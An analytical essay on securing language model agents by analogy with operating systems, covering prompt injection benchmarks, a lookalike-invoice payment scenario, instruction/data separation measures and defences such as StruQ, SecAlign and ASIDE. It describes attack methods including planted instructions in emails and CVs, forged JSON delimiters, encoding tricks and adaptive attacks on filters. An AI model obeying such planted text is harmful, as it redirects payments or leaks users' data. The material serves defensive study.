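# Where operating system security concepts fail for natural language interpreters

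## Operating system protection and language model agents

An operating system is a program that lets many other programs share one computer. It divides the memory, files and network connections among them and stops one program from reading or damaging what belongs to another. This protection has to hold even when a program is faulty or hostile, because people routinely run software they did not write and cannot inspect.

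A language model agent carries out requests in ordinary language, such as "book the cheapest flight on Friday", by letting a language model choose the actions. Along the way, the model reads emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. Some security researchers therefore propose treating the model as an operating system treats a program it does not trust. But operating system security concepts were developed for programs in formal languages. Some of their assumptions do not hold for a natural language interpreter like the model, which carries out instructions in ordinary language.

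### How an operating system contains a program

A process is a running program. Each process may perform any computation within its own region of memory, but the hardware blocks attempts to reach outside it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control of the machine. To open a file or send data over the network, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel in a fixed format with a name and arguments. The kernel checks the request against a policy, an explicit statement of which actions and flows of data are allowed, and then performs or refuses it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that on Unix-like systems almost every attempt to read stored data goes through a single call named "read".

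The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It includes the kernel, the policy and the hardware, but not the process, so nobody has to establish whether the process is honest.

Much of this thinking goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same machines and to let users with different clearances write their own programs there. Anderson found that the systems of the time gave some protection against accidents but virtually none against deliberate attacks by users. Nearly the whole operating system, often more than 100,000 instructions, ran with unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw anywhere in it could expose everything on the machine. He proposed putting the checks on running programs into one small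 mechanism. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out a vocabulary and eight design principles that security courses still teach.

Agent designers now borrow several ideas from this tradition and from programming languages. A fixed boundary between code and data keeps a computer from executing what it received as input. A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every access against the policy before it happens. It must be tamper-proof, always in use and small enough to verify. Least privilege gives a component only the permissions its task needs. A capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket", both names an object and grants the right to use it. Capabilities are one answer to the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use its own authority on the outsider's behalf. Labels record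 how secret or trusted a piece of data is and travel with it, so the system can control where the data goes after someone has read it. Type safety guarantees that a program never applies an operation to the wrong kind of value, such as treating a person's name as a memory address.

### How an agent works

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Picking one, appending it to the sequence and repeating the process produces text. The model alone cannot send an email or move money. To do so, it needs a harness, which is the ordinary program around it, and the two together make an agent. Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describe the loop roughly as follows.

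1. An event arrives, usually a message from the user, sometimes a scheduled trigger.
2. The harness assembles the context window, the single sequence of tokens that the model will read. It contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes from earlier sessions and the user's request.
3. The model reads the sequence and produces either text or a tool call, a structured request for an action with a name and arguments.
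4. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the sequence.
5. The model reads the longer sequence, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its limit on the number of steps. The harness then sends the reply.

The problem arises at step 4, because the result of a tool call may be an email or a web page. A stranger's text can then sit in the same sequence as the developer's instructions. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The model cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves.

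### The parts of an agent as parts of an operating system

The loop looks a good deal like a process making system calls, and the correspondence extends to most of the other parts.

| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Untrusted process | Decides what to request |
| Harness | Kernel | Executes or refuses requests |
| Tools | System calls | Offer the permitted kinds of action |
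| Context window | Process memory | Holds the working state |
| Saved notes and files | Disk storage | Survive from one session to the next |

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an operating system's user, who may fall for a phishing email and against whose mistakes the system must stay secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares the model to a hostile process instead. The process comparison fits better for most purposes because it leaves the human as the user for whom the process runs. Under either comparison, the harness must handle any tool call safely, whether it results from an attack, an honest mistake or a misaligned goal in the model, just as a kernel must handle any system call safely, including a malicious one.

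The analogy between operating systems and agents is imperfect in several places, starting with isolation. When a user chains programs together in a script on an ordinary computer, none can read another's memory, and they exchange data only through explicit channels. An agent's tools, however, all write their results into one context window, so whatever the first tool returned can influence how the model uses the next one. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found no deliberate attempt in any of them to separate the tools' results.

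The harness is also often a poor kernel. In many current agents, the model's output, the tools and the file access all operate at the same level of trust, and some security rules exist only as sentences in the context window, which the model may or may not follow. This weakness comes from how people have built agents so far, and engineers can fix much of it. For example, NemoClaw runs the entire agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network.

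The policy is harder to repair. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses that an agent has no developer who knows its task in advance, because the task arrives as a sentence from the user and may change halfway through. The permissions would have to come from that sentence. Conventional systems also enforce policy in layers. The kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser, which can tell websites apart, controls which site receives which cookie. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level actions, without an intermediate layer where a rule about invoices, for example, would naturally go.

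### Ambiguity, randomness and instability

An interpreter for a programming language such as Python follows a definition of what each statement means. A language model differs from such an interpreter in three ways, which are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

An instruction is ambiguous when it has no agreed formal meaning. The meaning of "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which no specification defines. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists the ambiguity of natural language among four practical obstacles to securing agents, because a misreading can reveal information without anyone breaking a rule that a machine could check.

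Randomness means that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Most of it is deliberate, because the software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers can turn this off by always taking the most probable token, but answers from commercial services still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to how computers round numbers and how servers batch requests. Because of rounding, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1, so the order of additions matters. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Routines that add in the same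 order regardless of batch size remove the effect.

Instability is sensitivity to wording. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) turned 1,530 questions into about 11,150 variants with the same correct answer. Some variants were paraphrases or swapped in synonyms, and others changed only the order or layout or added an irrelevant sentence. They counted how often an agent's final answer to a variant differed from its answer to the original question. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and set-up, with the amount of editing held equal, the rate of changed answers was 19.69 percentage points higher for paraphrases and synonyms than for the other edits. Leaving out the Qwen family cut the gap to 11.10 points. In a follow-up on a further model, the first action usually stayed the same and the reasoning diverged from the second step on, which would make the change hard to spot early.

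The size of these figures calls for some caution because seven of the ten models in the main study are small, with nine billion parameters or fewer, and the study tested mathematics and question answering rather than tasks that use real tools. A small model also judged whether each paraphrase preserved the question's meaning, so some of the gap may come from paraphrases that changed it.

A fixed random seed makes the draw of tokens repeatable. Combined with routines whose results don't depend on batch size, it removes randomness but not ambiguity or instability. Even when the model is perfectly repeatable, the word "sensitive" is still open to interpretation, and the model may still act differently when the sender of an email changes a word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a deterministic model can still produce forbidden actions once an adversary alters its input. Operating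 systems never needed processes to be predictable, so randomness in the model does little harm to a kernel-like harness. Ambiguity does more harm because it gets into the policy, and instability undermines any defence that consists of telling the model to behave.

### Prompt injection and how AgentDojo measures it

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted content, text that someone other than the user or developer may have written, makes the model depart from its task. Willison coined the term in 2022 after SQL injection, in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. Researchers also use the term for direct attacks, in which the user's own input overrides the developer's instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this direct form to Perez and Ribeiro (2022). The indirect form, which Greshake and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the main worry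 for a personal assistant. The attacker never talks to the model but plants text where the agent will later fetch it, and the user is honest and unaware of the attack.

Many of the experiments on defences use the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has tools, invented data, a set of user tasks and a set of attacker's goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment turns 97 user tasks into 629 security cases. Ordinary code then judges the outcome by inspecting the state of the simulated accounts. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

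The benchmark reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that refuses every request scores zero. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A filter can also achieve a low rate by discarding harmless text. Ma and colleagues found that two such filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model they tested.

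They also found that the fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo make many defences look more effective than they are. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded in 28.0 per cent of cases. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases even with no defence installed, so any defence tested there against that attack would have looked excellent.

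### The plumber's invoice

Suppose a user has an assistant with access to her email, contacts and payments. She types, "Pay the plumber's invoice that came this morning and tell him it's done." The plumber has sent an invoice with an amount and a bank account number. An attacker has also sent one, with the same layout but the attacker's account number, from an address that differs from the plumber's by one letter. Her contacts contain the plumber's name and email address but no bank details.

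The harness puts her sentence into the context window. The model calls the inbox search tool, and the harness appends the results, which include both invoices. The model then has to fill in the arguments for a payment and then for an email.

The attacker can use the lookalike in two ways. It may contain a sentence addressed to the assistant, such as a request to forward the user's contacts, which would lead to an action the user never asked for. Or it may contain only a false account number, so that the assistant makes the payment the user asked for but sends the money to the wrong person. Ma and colleagues count both as injection. The false account number could also fool a human bookkeeper, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it because it is not an instruction.

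Taking tools away does not help much here either. The agent needs the payment tool to pay the real bill, and the same tool can pay the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found this overlap in 17 per cent of AgentDojo's cases, where the tools for the user's task were sufficient for the attack. Willison advises people never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. This errand needs all three, because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the plumber expects a reply.

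AgentDojo's banking environment includes a request much like the errand, to pay the bill in a file named "bill-december-2023.txt". Ma and colleagues class it as a request in which the user names the action but leaves some of its details to outside content. They place this kind between requests that specify everything and requests that leave even the choice of action to outside content, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the other two kinds of request.

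Paying the plumber can move to the safe end of that scale only if the user looks up the amount and account number and types them in herself, which is most of the work she wanted to hand over. An assistant that ignored all text from outsiders would be safe from the attacker but unable to get the details it needs to pay the plumber.

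## The boundary between code and data

A computer stores programs and data in the same memory, as the same kind of bytes. A byte that makes the processor return from a routine could also be part of a photograph, and its value does not show which it is. Conventional systems therefore record in advance where instructions may come from and protect that record from attackers. A component such as the processor or a database engine then enforces the boundary before anything executes.

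### Memory that is writable or executable but never both

The classic attack on this boundary is the buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name and copies in the input without checking its length. A longer input overwrites neighbouring memory, which often holds the address where the processor resumes when the current routine ends. An attacker can send machine code followed by a new address that points back to that code, and the processor then runs the attacker's input as part of the program.

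The remedy works on pages, the blocks of memory (typically 4,096 bytes) that the kernel allocates. Each page has permission bits, which the kernel sets and the processor checks on every access. Under the rule W^X ("write xor execute"), no page is writable and executable at the same time. Input has to be stored in a writable page, which therefore can't be executable. When the forged address sends the processor there for its next instruction, the processor raises a fault and the kernel normally stops the program. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) dates the hardware bit behind this rule to AMD processors of 2003 and its wide adoption by operating systems to 2004.

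Attackers soon got around W^X without breaking it. In return-oriented programming, the attacker writes a list of addresses instead of code. Each address points to a few instructions that already exist in the program and end with a return. One fragment might load a number, and another might make a system call. Every return takes the next address off the list, so the fragments run in the order the attacker chose. A large program usually contains enough fragments for almost any purpose.

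An attacker can control a computation without executing any bytes they wrote, because W^X restricts which bytes may run but not the order in which they run. Even the hardware boundary between code and data is therefore partial, so systems now combine W^X with other defences, such as placing code at random addresses and checking that jumps go only to expected places.

### An SQL query, parsed before the user's string arrives

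Databases offer a cleaner case. Suppose a plumbing firm's website lets customers look up what they owe by typing their surname. The careless way to build the query is to paste the surname into a line of SQL, the language in which programs address databases:

```
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'Okafor'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a' = 'a` instead of a surname turns the query into this:

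```
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the string early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the website displays every customer's bill.

A parameterised query sends the command and the surname separately:

```
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?
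```

1. The website sends this template to the database engine, with nothing from the visitor in it.
2. The engine parses the template into a tree. The tree has one condition, an equality with the column "customer" on the left and an empty slot for a text value on the right.
3. The website sends the visitor's string, and the engine binds it to the slot as a value.
4. The engine runs the query and compares each customer's name with the 14 characters `x' OR 'a' = 'a`. No customer has that name, so it returns nothing.

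In a parameterized query, the database engine parses the template before it receives the string, so no string can add a branch to the parse tree. This holds even for dangerous inputs that nobody anticipated. However, developers lose this protection if they paste a visitor's text into the template itself.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery. It is now rare on websites because better defaults and methods have spread.

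### Recognising input before acting on it

Language-theoretic security generalises from such cases to the rule that developers should write a grammar for acceptable input and have a small recogniser check the whole input against it before any other code processes it. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) applies the theory of formal languages, which are sets of strings that a grammar defines exactly, to the input that programs accept. If an invoice number consists of "INV-" and six digits, the recogniser accepts "INV-004213" and rejects the same string with a quotation mark on the end.

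*From “shotgun parsers” to more secure stacks* (Bratus, Patterson and Hirsch, 2013) uses the term "shotgun parser" for input checks scattered through the code that processes the input. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on earlier parts of the input.

The approach also limits how expressive an input language should be. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* advises designers to avoid languages so expressive that no program can decide, for every input, whether it belongs to the language. Where security depends on two parsers agreeing, such as a filter and the program behind it, designers should use only the simpler classes of grammar, for which an algorithm can establish whether two grammars describe the same language. Otherwise an attacker may find an input that the two parsers read differently, which Sassaman and colleagues call a parse tree differential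 attack.

Checking input against a formal grammar before acting on it does not suit ordinary language. The headers of an email have a grammar, but the body may contain any sentence, so a recogniser has no basis for rejecting one. A language model also has no separate recognition stage. It interprets a text and determines the response in a single computation, so it resembles an extreme form of shotgun parser, a program that mixes input checking with processing.

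### Only a next token

David C's case against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection starts from the fact that SQL distinguishes instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which a query uses or stores. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", whoever wrote the text before it. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The system has no equivalent of a SQL parameter that would make the model treat the CV only as data.

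He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. In his view, training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage.

This shows that a guarantee is missing, not that models must fail. A person reading a letter also receives a single stream of words, but can usually tell a quoted order from a real one. A model might learn to do the same, since developers mark each part of the context window as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself.

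However, models do not learn to use these markers reliably. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from its markers, so they can give a stranger's text the user's authority if it sounds like the user.

Models also interpret punctuation loosely. An email tool typically returns messages in JSON, a format that uses braces and quotation marks to separate fields such as "sender" and "body". *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts imitation braces and quotation marks in the body of an email, so that it appears to contain a second email from someone else. An ordinary parser still treats the body as a single field, because the tool escapes the quotation marks by adding a character that marks them as plain text.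 Models often treat them as real boundaries anyway. Across six models, such attacks on JSON succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attempts. This is a parse tree differential in which one of the two parsers, the model, has no fixed grammar. Escaping is a standard defence against injection in other software, but it does not reliably prevent this attack.

### A measure of separation

To find out how well models keep the two apart, one first has to define what that means. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction argument and a data argument. Its output is a probability distribution over possible replies. They take a task s, a piece of data d and a probe x, which is a short request of its own. They then compare what the model does when the probe sits in the data with what it does when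 the probe sits in the instructions:

separation of g = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

The plus sign joins two texts, D is some measure of how much two distributions differ, and the average runs over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that only concatenated its two arguments would receive the same text in both cases, so it would score zero.

The formula gives a high score for any difference, so a model that carried out requests in the data and ignored those in the instructions would also score well. The version that Zverev and colleagues actually compute avoids this problem. Each of their probes has a one-word answer that is very unlikely to appear unless the model answers the probe. In one case, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." If the word "murder" appears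 in the reply, the model has answered the probe.

The score is based only on the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and is the share of these that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, its score is 20/80, or 25 per cent.

On 9,160 such cases, nine models scored between 13.3 per cent (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2 per cent (Gemma-2B), and GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones in the same family, possibly because small models struggle to carry out two tasks at once. The problem can also arise without an attacker. In another example, a model told only to summarise some emails sent a reply because a colleague had written to ask for confirmation.

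These scores are for 2024 models, and the test made the task harder by putting the data in the user's message, which developers train models to obey. A prompt that explicitly marked the data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3 per cent. Searching for the answer word can also make models look worse than they are, because the word may occur inside a longer one or a model may quote the probe without following it, as *SecOPD* (2026) points out. Even at its best, GPT-4 followed hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data.

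### The inseparability theorem

A better model might close the gap that such tests measure, but Pant and colleagues argued in June 2026 that, for a broad class of models, nothing inside the model can guarantee that the gap is closed. Their theorem has three premises about how the model works.

**Shared embedding.** A model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. It looks up embeddings in the same table for all text, so "pay" in the user's request and "pay" in the attacker's email get identical embeddings.

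**No enforced provenance.** Provenance is the record of where a text came from. The embedding has no provenance tag that later stages must respect. The model receives each token's position, but that doesn't identify who wrote it. Markers between the parts of the context window are themselves text, so an attacker can write them too. A careful harness can strip out exact copies, but the attacks by Choi and colleagues suggest that inexact copies may be enough.

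A language model makes control decisions, such as whether to refuse, authorise a tool call or write to memory, in the same pipeline that processes untrusted text. It computes these decisions through attention, a step in which each position in the sequence takes in a weighted sum of information from other positions. The model can use an untrusted email only if the weights on the email's positions add up to more than zero, and in that case the email also contributes to the decision.

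Pant and colleagues then ask how well anyone could recover a passage's provenance from the model's internal representation of it, meaning the numbers that the model computes for it. When trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

error = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of passage. To calculate it, one takes the difference in probability for each possible representation, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the sum. The result is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose there are only three possible representations:

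| Representation | Probability for trusted text | Probability for untrusted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The differences add up to 1.6, so the total variation distance is half that, 0.8, and the lowest possible error is (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10 per cent. The best detector labels A and B as trusted and C as untrusted. It errs only on untrusted passages that land on B, which are a fifth of the untrusted half, or 10 per cent of all passages.

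An attacker who knows this rule will write only passages that map to B, and the detector will accept all of them. If the detector treats B as untrusted instead, it will reject 30 per cent of the trusted text. The average error therefore understates the problem when an attacker chooses the input.

The theorem concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control, which requires that two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same control decisions, however they are encoded. One message has unlimited encodings. An attacker can swap letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, convert the text to base64 (a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits) or append a meaningless string. Training can cover only finitely many of these, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the rest the same way. Pant and colleagues conclude that no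 mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee the property or, therefore, perfectly prevent prompt injection.

### What the theorem establishes

Pant and colleagues found that 61.5 to 82.3 per cent of the tokens in a collection of system prompts, the developers' standing instructions, also occurred in users' messages. This overlap between embeddings is trivial, because any two bodies of English text share most of their common words. Code and data in a computer's memory also share byte values, but W^X still works because the permission bit is stored outside the byte.

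The overlap that matters is between later representations, after the model has combined each token with its context, and the theorem assumes this overlap without proving it. As support, Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with users' messages inside Llama 3.1 8B. The distance between them rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But this distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, whereas the formula uses total variation. Two sets of points can lie close together, and so have a small discrepancy, without sharing any points, so the figures are compatible with overlap but do not demonstrate it.

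Other evidence suggests that the overlap is small in ordinary text and grows when text is written to deceive. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of the same Llama model. After several layers, the classifiers could reliably distinguish instructions from data, even on prompts designed so that the words alone gave no clue. But those prompts were not written to imitate a trusted source. Ye and colleagues studied text that was, and found that models represented it internally much like the source it imitated. The assumption is probably true of current models under attack, but this is an observation about those models, not a consequence of their architecture.

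A more serious difficulty is that semantic-faithful control differs from separating instructions from data. An agent that obeys every instruction in every email, whether in plain English or in base64, has the property perfectly, because texts with the same meaning always lead it to the same decision. Yet anyone can hijack it. A model that refuses a harmful request in English but fails to recognise the same request in base64 lacks the property, even though it has not mistaken data for an instruction. The theorem is closer to the problem of instability, where a change of wording changes the action, than to prompt injection, and its conclusion about injection needs a further argument.

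Pant and colleagues also overreach in the last step of the proof, where they infer that the decision on an unseen encoding differs because training does not guarantee that it will be the same. A model may still make the same decision without that guarantee. In their own experiment, they tried five injection techniques on two small models, and both models refused the harmful request every time. Only the length and wording of the replies changed, which the researchers acknowledge does not violate the property.

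The narrower claim that training on examples cannot by itself certify a boundary still holds. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents a theorem that addresses the confusion of instructions and data more directly. If a model learns to separate commands from data by their content alone, some text will make it treat untrusted words as a command "with non-zero probability". That condition is easy to meet, since a model that samples its tokens at random gives some probability to almost any output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that leave the separation to the model.

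### Architectures outside the theorem

Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design. The first processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that communicate only through a narrow interface. The second restricts attention so that untrusted positions cannot feed into control decisions. In the third, an external policy engine decides on tool calls and memory writes, and the model can only submit requests. This third design leaves the model unchanged and puts the boundary where an operating system does, between an untrusted process and the kernel.

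They also consider ASIDE exempt from the theorem. The harness labels each segment of text as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. An attacker cannot undo the rotation, because the label is never part of the text. Some injections still succeed: averaged over six models, the success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one test and only from 45 to 36 per cent on another.

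The rotation gives the model information that it has to learn to use, whereas the processor always enforces a no-execute (NX) bit. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine building memory protection on a "probabilistic NX bit". If a check is right 99 per cent of the time, attackers can search for inputs in the 1 per cent it gets wrong.

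### Instructions that an agent should follow

Even a perfect syntactic separation of instructions from data would leave a semantic problem, because users often want an agent to follow instructions that it finds during a task. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, and it can download "skills", which are written directions for a type of task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue from a software project's issue list. It finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. In their view, the mechanism is the same as in prompt injection, and the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

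Benchmarks have begun to include tasks that require agents to follow instructions in the content they read. Every user task in *AgentDyn* (2026) has at least one such instruction that the agent needs in order to finish, so an agent that treated everything it read as inert data would fail by design. Ma and colleagues sorted the benchmark's 60 tasks by how much the user had specified. Only 18 were fully specified, while 30 left details to outside content and 12 did not specify even what to do.

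Web browsers have a comparable problem, because a page can load code from other sites while the user is reading it. The browser limits what this code can do, without trying to classify it as data or judge whether it is malicious. The page's owner lists the sites from which scripts may come, and the browser refuses scripts from any others. The browser can also compare a script with a fingerprint of the version the owner approved, restrict which data the script can read, and confine outside material to its own frame.

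Christodorescu and colleagues find that agents lack the two things these measures depend on. A script comes from a definite web address, but the source of an instruction is hard to establish once it is in the context window. Limits on what a new instruction can cause are either absent or consist of training the model to give it less weight. A web page also has an owner who chose its scripts, whereas the user of an agent has usually chosen only the original request and expects the agent to find out the rest.

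### The account number on the invoice

In the plumber's case, the two problems occur in the same line. Both invoices contain some version of "pay to this account", which is grammatically an instruction but is also the data the assistant needs for the errand. A parser that removed the line as an instruction would leave the plumber unpaid, and one that passed on the account number as data would also pass on the attacker's.

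Choi and colleagues measured this gap by testing advanced agent defences against both kinds of injection. Injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of cases, but false data disguised as trusted data, such as a sender's name, succeeded in up to 50.0 per cent.

Part of this is again a parsing problem. The mail server records which address an email came from, and ordinary code in the harness can compare it with the plumber's address in the user's contacts. This would catch the lookalike address, which differs by one letter, and braces or quotation marks in the body could not affect the result as long as the code makes the comparison and not the model. The check would not help against an attacker who had broken into the plumber's own mailbox, because the address would be genuine and the account number would be false even if the whole message were read correctly.

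A parameterised query has the same limit. It would correctly store the attacker's account number in the user's bookkeeping software as a string, without running it as code, but the next payment would still go to the attacker. To identify the plumber's account number, the assistant needs a source that the attacker could not have written, such as the record of an earlier payment.

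## Training models to keep instructions and data apart

A language model has no equivalent of the no-execute bit, so developers try to teach it to keep instructions and data apart. In all of the methods, ordinary code in the harness marks each piece of text to show the model where it came from, and the model then has to treat the marked text differently. Code can apply the marks every time, but whether the model treats the text differently depends on training, or merely on a request in the prompt.

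### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, works on an unmodified model. In the simplest version, the harness puts a delimiter, such as a random string, before and after each email or web page, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in between. A second version marks the text throughout by putting a special character between all the words, so "pay to this account" becomes "pay^to^this^account". A third encodes the whole text, for example in base64, and relies on the model to decode it. Prompt sandwiching, a related technique, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

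In the SQL attack, the visitor used a quotation mark to close the string early. A random delimiter prevents this because an attacker who cannot guess it cannot close the marked passage. But the model may still follow instructions inside the passage, because that text still affects which token the model chooses next.

### A priority order among sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones.

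"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training example. When instructions are compatible, the parts of a request such as "write a short poem in Spanish" are spread over different ranks, and the model is trained to answer the whole request. When instructions conflict, the model is trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. This first version treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, which rules out tasks where an agent has to follow directions it finds there.

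An operating system also ranks its users, but its kernel looks up who owns a process and checks the owner against the policy. Under the instruction hierarchy, the harness assigns the rank and the model makes the comparison. The model can get the rank wrong when a stranger's text sounds like the developer's. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Jia and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained on the hierarchy. Existing attacks, not adapted to the defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 would mean complete success.

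### StruQ and SecAlign

Chen, Piet and colleagues modelled StruQ (2024), short for "structured queries", on the parameterised query. The developer's code passes the instruction and the data to a front end as separate arguments. The front end joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each part begins, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data.

The researchers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples in this format. Some examples have an extra instruction planted in the data. The main instruction might be "What is the total on this invoice?" and the data an invoice with the added line "Write a poem about drains". The correct answer in training is just the total, so the model learns not to answer requests in the data slot.

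SecAlign, a successor from some of the same researchers, also shows the model what not to answer. Each example consists of an input x with a planted instruction, a preferred answer y₊ to the user's instruction and a rejected answer y₋ to the planted one. Training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 1, the probability of the preferred answer has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, and that of the rejected answer has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. The ratios are then 2 and 1/4, the bracket is log 8, and σ gives 8/9. The loss is about 0.12, down from 0.69 at the start, when both ratios were 1.

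The design prevents an attacker from forging the reserved tokens, so each text reaches the model in the right slot. But training only makes the model unlikely to follow instructions in the data slot, whereas a database engine cannot execute a bound value. The formula also averages over the training examples, so the effect of training is not guaranteed to carry over to inputs unlike them.

These examples also do not teach the model to doubt the data. When the user asks it to pay the lookalike invoice, the model is supposed to take the account number from the data slot, even though that number is false.

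### Different embeddings for instructions and data

ASIDE, the method of Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, puts the mark into the embeddings instead of the text. The model rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees by splitting its list of numbers into pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). If the embedding of "pay" begins with (3, 1) in an instruction, it begins with (−1, 3) in an email. The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation adds no parameters to the model, and the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary examples without attacks.

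ASIDE builds more of the separation into the model's design than the other methods do, because the same word always enters the model as a different vector depending on whether it comes from instructions or data. This guarantees a difference only at the input, and the later layers still have to learn to use it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

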